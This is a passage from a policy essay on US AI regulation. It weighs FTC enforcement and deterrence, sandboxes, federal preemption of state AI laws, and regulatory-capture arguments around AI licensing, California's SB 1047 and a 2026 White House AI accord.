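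Even a successful case would come too late, because an injunction can stop further sales but cannot undo the deaths or recall published weights. Damages would not solve the problem either. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion disaster, so it has a financial reason to consider only a fifth of the harm. The September proposal includes no damages unless Congress adds them.

The best reply is that the FTC could sue before any attack, because likely injury is enough. It would need evidence of what the model could do, most of which would come from the developer's own tests. Requiring developers to test and report would therefore make after-the-fact enforcement more effective, but Szóka's proposal might displace such laws, including SB 53. He and his co-authors also wanted limits on state investigations of AI companies, because they feared that attorneys general would use such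 investigations to pressure companies over their models' output.

Existing law is better suited to a model that causes harm by acting on its own, because there is no criminal user to blame. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability covers what a company's autonomous agents do, although criminal hacking laws may not extend that far.

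### Deterrence without penalties for a first offence

After-the-fact enforcement protects people mainly by making companies careful beforehand. Suppose an unfair practice earns a company $10 million a month, and there is a 50 percent chance that an enforcer stops it after 20 months. By then the company has earned $200 million.

| What the court can order | Cost to the company if caught | Expected profit over 20 months |
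|---|---|---|
| Stop the practice | Nothing for past conduct | $200 million |
| Stop, and refund all the earnings | $200 million | $100 million |
| Stop, refund, and pay a $200 million penalty | $400 million | Zero |

Neither an injunction alone nor a full refund makes the practice unprofitable, because the company keeps the money whenever it isn't caught. To remove the profit, the payment has to equal the gain divided by the chance of being caught.

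The table leaves out legal costs, lost customers and future penalties. A company that violates an FTC order faces civil penalties, so a second offence is more expensive than the first. These costs may be enough to deter well-known firms with many repeat customers, but they are much less of a deterrent to a small firm that sells a harmful product quickly and then closes.

Another FTC power could fill part of the gap. Once the agency has ruled against a practice in a fully litigated administrative case, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. But the AI cases have all ended in settlements, which do not trigger this power. The lack of rulings, which Szóka and his colleagues complained about, therefore weakens deterrence as well as making the law less clear.

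Their objection to penalties is still reasonable, since a company that cannot tell what is illegal may abandon useful products along with harmful ones. But the objection applies much less to a company that knows its product is hurting people than to one that makes an honest mistake about a new practice. Congress could address most of this objection by limiting first-offence penalties to knowing violations.

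### Regulatory sandboxes

The October filing also endorses regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which firms may test products with some rules waived. Fourteen states had created sandboxes for various industries, and Utah had one for AI. Dunstan and his co-authors saw the SANDBOX Act, which Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, as a workable federal model.

Under that bill, an AI developer or user could ask for a waiver of particular federal rules. The applicant would have to explain how the benefits outweighed the risks, including the risk of unfair or deceptive practices. Firms in the programme would report how many consumers they served and how they were reducing risk. The White House science office would report to Congress each year on the benefits, the harms and the rules that agencies had waived.

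A waiver is still a form of permission. Officials grant it case by case, and the applicant has to argue that the product is safe, which is a mild version of the burden that Szóka's side resists elsewhere. But the waiver leaves the firm freer than before, because an existing rule already blocks the product. Sandboxes would matter most in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and would do little for a general-purpose chatbot, which needs no federal permit.

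### Preemption by Congress, not by agencies

Szóka wants federal law to preempt (override) state law, but only if Congress enacts the preemption. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Critics said it would block consumer protection cases. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft it, denied this in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. The September filing was partly an answer to those critics, since it proposed replacing the state laws with a federal law that states could enforce.

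The Trump administration was also looking for ways to act without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested that the agency might rely on a provision against state laws that prohibit telecommunications services.

Dunstan and colleagues replied that an agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and that the FCC's powers cover communication by wire and radio. Telecommunications means transmitting a user's information unchanged, whereas an AI system can run entirely inside a data centre. They argued that even an AI system that sends data over a network is no different from Netflix, which the FCC does not regulate. They compared FCC control of AI to the Department of Transportation regulating farms because produce travels by road. They agreed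 that preemption was necessary and urged Congress to enact it "as quickly as possible". Szóka had argued similarly about net neutrality.

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. At the ceremony he said that developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). This sounds closer to licensing than to anything Szóka has proposed. Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order did not itself preempt any law. It directed the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold. It also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter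 truthful AI outputs. Bullock thought the threat to funding could have the greatest effect, because some states might drop their laws to keep the money.

Szóka does not appear to have published a response to the order, but his colleague Jung did. In *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, published in February, Jung (2026) argued that a policy statement could not displace state law. Section 5 does not mention preemption or take over the whole field of consumer protection. The FTC would have to show that companies could not obey both federal and state law, and it would need to write a formal rule, which could take years. Jung added that no state law then in effect required AI models to mislead people, and that Section 5 covers deception only in commerce, so it does not apply to a model's opinions on political subjects.

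The FTC went ahead on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado had already repealed that law, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*.

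TechFreedom had asked the FTC for a policy statement on AI, but one that explained the agency's past cases. The July proposal also exposes a weakness in Szóka's plan, which does poorly on his own test of how opponents would use an agency's powers. His statute would let the FTC take over a state's lawsuit and make courts give substantial weight to the agency's interpretations, including one like that in the July proposal.

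By June 2026 the White House had turned back to Congress, as Jung wanted. The Justice Department had helped to block Colorado's law in court, but Jung pointed out in his June article for the Washington Legal Foundation that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just released the draft Great American AI Act, which would block state rules for model development for three years. The bill is narrower than what Szóka proposed because it would leave general state laws alone.

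State attorneys general, who would do much of the enforcement under Szóka's plan, have opposed broad preemption. In November 2025, 36 of them from both parties urged Congress not to ban state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They listed existing state laws on sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and voter deception. Mondaq's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports their argument that narrow new laws complement general consumer protection law and let states respond quickly, for example to chatbots that interact with children.

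Szóka's plan only partly addresses this. Attorneys general could still use the unfairness test to sue over a chatbot that harmed children. But deceiving voters is usually not a commercial practice, so on Jung's own reading, Section 5 would often not cover it. If Congress displaced state laws on voter deception, it would need to write a replacement.

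## Regulatory capture and the influence of AI safety advocates

State attorneys general would lose power under broad preemption, which gives them a self-interested reason to oppose it. Critics of AI regulation often raise similar suspicions about its supporters. Some accuse large AI companies of favouring licensing because it would shut out smaller rivals. Others say that a small, well-funded movement worried about human extinction has steered legislation. Either accusation could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

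### How capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve an organised interest, often the regulated firms, over the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms while its costs are spread across everyone else. Suppose a rule gives ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The customers lose twice as much as the firms gain, but $2 is too little to make lobbying worthwhile for any one customer.

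Stigler thought control over new entrants was among the most valuable favours a government could grant. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, explained in 1983 why such rules also attract sincere supporters. Baptists backed bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers benefited because legal shops closed for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act.

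A rule can also protect large firms when nobody intends it to. Suppose a new AI rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is half of a $10 million budget but only 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one, so a small developer may close or never start, while a large one barely notices. This happens only if the cost is fixed and the rule covers small firms.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing and compared it to a driving test: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license."

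A writer in Reason applied Yandle's theory to both men. The writer allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic, but added that a market sheltered by government would also give OpenAI a first-mover advantage. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called the plan a "regulatory moat" and observed that licensing is easy to recommend when your company already has billions in support. Thierer's version, in R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, requires no scheming. Lawmakers who lack expertise ask the leading firms for help, and those firms end up writing the rules.

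Non-libertarians also criticized licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) dismissed it as impractical and anti-competitive, but recommended enforceable AI standards and a dedicated regulator. A person can therefore accept the whole argument about moats and still want rules that apply before release.

### What Szóka and his colleagues have said

Szóka does not appear to have made any direct public statement about AI licensing, existential risk from AI, the AI safety movement or effective altruism. (Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and some prioritize preventing extinction.) The lists of AI work that TechFreedom attaches to its press releases include no title on existential risk. His distrust of agency discretion would be a reason to oppose a licensing agency, but he has not made that argument.

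Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's internet policy counsel, has come closer to the subject. He discussed AI "doomers" on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free the Economy* podcast and wrote a Substack post called "AI and the End of the World". According to TechFreedom, he called the panic over AI "the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies" in 2026. He was arguing that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, so the remark is more about censorship than human extinction.

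Andy Jung's September 2024 comments on draft federal guidance about the misuse of AI models are TechFreedom's closest engagement with safety policy. TechFreedom quoted him as objecting that the draft "ignores the benefits of open source altogether". This is a criticism of the government's method and does not depend on any view of the safety movement. The SB 1047 veto letter was also polite about motives, acknowledging that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", according to the text NetChoice published.

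Other writers have used harsher language, though it is not evidence of what Szóka thinks. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* blamed SB 1047 on "a radical E.A. faction". An article in City Journal, a magazine that has published TechFreedom's work, called effective altruists' attempts to slow launches at OpenAI "thoroughly elitist".

### Political control of agencies

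Szóka has said more about presidents and parties forcing an agency to do what they want. He addressed the FTC on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. His remarks appear in *Comments of TechFreedom at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Szóka and Jung, 2024), where only Jung's part deals with AI.

Szóka began with a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, which described the FTC as a non-partisan body and upheld limits on the president's power to fire its members. He said that Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, had made the agency "more partisan than ever" by declaring that all its decisions were political. He asked Khan to stop work on anything without bipartisan support and to resign by Inauguration Day. He argued that if she stayed, Trump would get the chance to fire her and attack the precedent in court.

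He was at least as worried about what Trump might do. "No sane person should want this breakdown in the FTC's bipartisan structure," he said of the possibility that Trump would also fire the other two Democrats. He argued that debate among commissioners improves their decisions and helps the agency win in court. He also warned that direct presidential control would probably end the agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from Europe to the United States, because European law requires an independent American supervisor. Trump fired both Democrats in March 2025, after Khan had left.

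These remarks suggest that Szóka dislikes broad agency powers partly because a different party will eventually hold them. But an agency independent of the president can still serve an industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a bipartisan commission, yet it protected the established airlines for decades. Commissioners can expose a favour to industry by dissenting, but only if some of them oppose it.

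### Who wanted SB 1047

Safety advocates openly played a large part in SB 1047. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and sponsors often help write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation researches large-scale risks from AI, was one of three co-sponsors. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, "helped shape" the bill, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Episode 70* describes how Thomas Woodside of the fund and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, lobbied legislators and worked on amendments.

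The rest of the coalition had other concerns. Encode Justice organizes young people to campaign against many kinds of AI harm. Economic Security California Action, the third co-sponsor, argued for the bill on grounds of corporate accountability and public access to computing power in its press release *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a letter of support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Senate had passed the bill 32–1.

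Another bill better shows what the movement could achieve alone. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a federal act that would have created a true licensing regime. According to Reason's article on effective altruism, companies would have needed permits, and the agency's administrator could have shut down the most advanced AI development for six months. In mid-2024 the draft had no sponsor in Congress. Safety advocates could put a subject on the agenda and draft a bill, but they needed allies to pass one, and even SB 1047 was vetoed.

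The evidence for the claim that large firms use regulation to exclude rivals is much weaker. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. OpenAI's opposition is especially hard to reconcile with the theory, because its chief executive had asked for something stricter than the bill a year earlier. A defender of the theory could answer that OpenAI wanted to design the rules that would exclude its rivals. That may be true, but SB 1047 would then not be an example of such rules.

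Anthropic's support also fits poorly with regulatory capture. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that the company made its support conditional on amendments, including the removal of a proposed state division for advanced models. A company that hoped to capture a regulator would be unlikely to ask the legislature to drop it from the bill. Still, Anthropic can be both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's story, because its leaders warn of catastrophe and also run one of the largest AI companies.

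*California's Gift to Big Tech*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, predicted that the bill would make it "nearly impossible for smaller companies to compete". The bill's thresholds make that hard to believe. A developer with a $10 million budget would have been exempt, and a $5 million compliance cost would have been 5 percent of the training cost of the cheapest covered model. Compliance would have been a real problem for a company that spent just over $10 million fine-tuning a very large model, since the same $5 million would have equalled about half of what it spent. Small firms might also have suffered indirectly, because many build their products on free models that Meta and others might have stopped releasing.

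Both camps said they were resisting the largest companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for a veto that would let small entrepreneurs and academics dominate instead of "big tech". Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, called the same veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

### Money and motives

Stigler's theory does explain the campaign against SB 1047. The duties would have fallen on a handful of companies, giving them a strong reason to organise, while any benefit would have been spread across the public. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial in favour of the bill, names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the campaign's leader and reports that it hired a confidant of Newsom as a lobbyist. Google also lobbied hard, and was a major donor to three members of Congress who criticised the bill. The political scientist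 Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation that would have served the public. The term applies here only if SB 1047 would have served the public, which the lobbying cannot show.

Almost everyone in the dispute had something at stake, and TechFreedom's interests deserve the same scrutiny. TechFreedom signed the veto letter with NetChoice, whose *Comment for the Record* (2025) describes the group as "a trade association of leading internet businesses". It also has reported ties to Google and to Facebook, whose parent company is Meta, and both companies opposed the bill. On the other side, Reason's writer said effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars behind "AI doomers".

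| Participant | Position on SB 1047 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Opposed | Would have carried the duties and liability |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Invests in AI companies |
| TechFreedom | Signed the veto letter | Reported ties to Google and Facebook |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Same duties as its rivals, but a reputation for safety |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsor | Ties to donors worried about AI risk |
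| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Supported | Members compete with AI-generated performances |

These interests don't show who was right, because an argument can be sound or unsound whether or not the person making it stands to gain. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Anyone could check that claim against the bill without knowing the author's finances. The bill threatened perjury charges for lying about a model, not for poor foresight.

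A speaker's motive matters more when the audience has to take a claim on trust. Meta warned that developers would release fewer open models, which was partly a prediction about its own conduct. A safety researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe may also rest on judgement that outsiders cannot check. In both cases, the speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it does little to show that the claim is false.

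### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page text asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with roles for outside evaluators and independent supervision at board level, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

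So far the accord does not shield its signatories from competition. It places no duty on companies that did not sign, and a start-up needs nobody's approval to compete with those that did. The more immediate worry is lenient oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Avani Desai saw a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, since an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient.

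Neither Szóka nor TechFreedom appears to have commented publicly on the accord. It closely resembles the industry self-regulation that he and Thierer recommended in 2009, and it requires no permit. It fits less well with his 2024 remarks on political control, because a president who obtains promises directly from companies bypasses Congress, the courts and any bipartisan commission.

The companies' conduct under the accord will be a better test of capture than its text. If they hire lenient auditors and define their own oversight narrowly, Wheeler's objection will look correct. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations". If Congress later required the same controls of every developer, with a fixed cost and no exemption for small firms, the signatories would gain the protection from competition that libertarians feared from Altman's licences.
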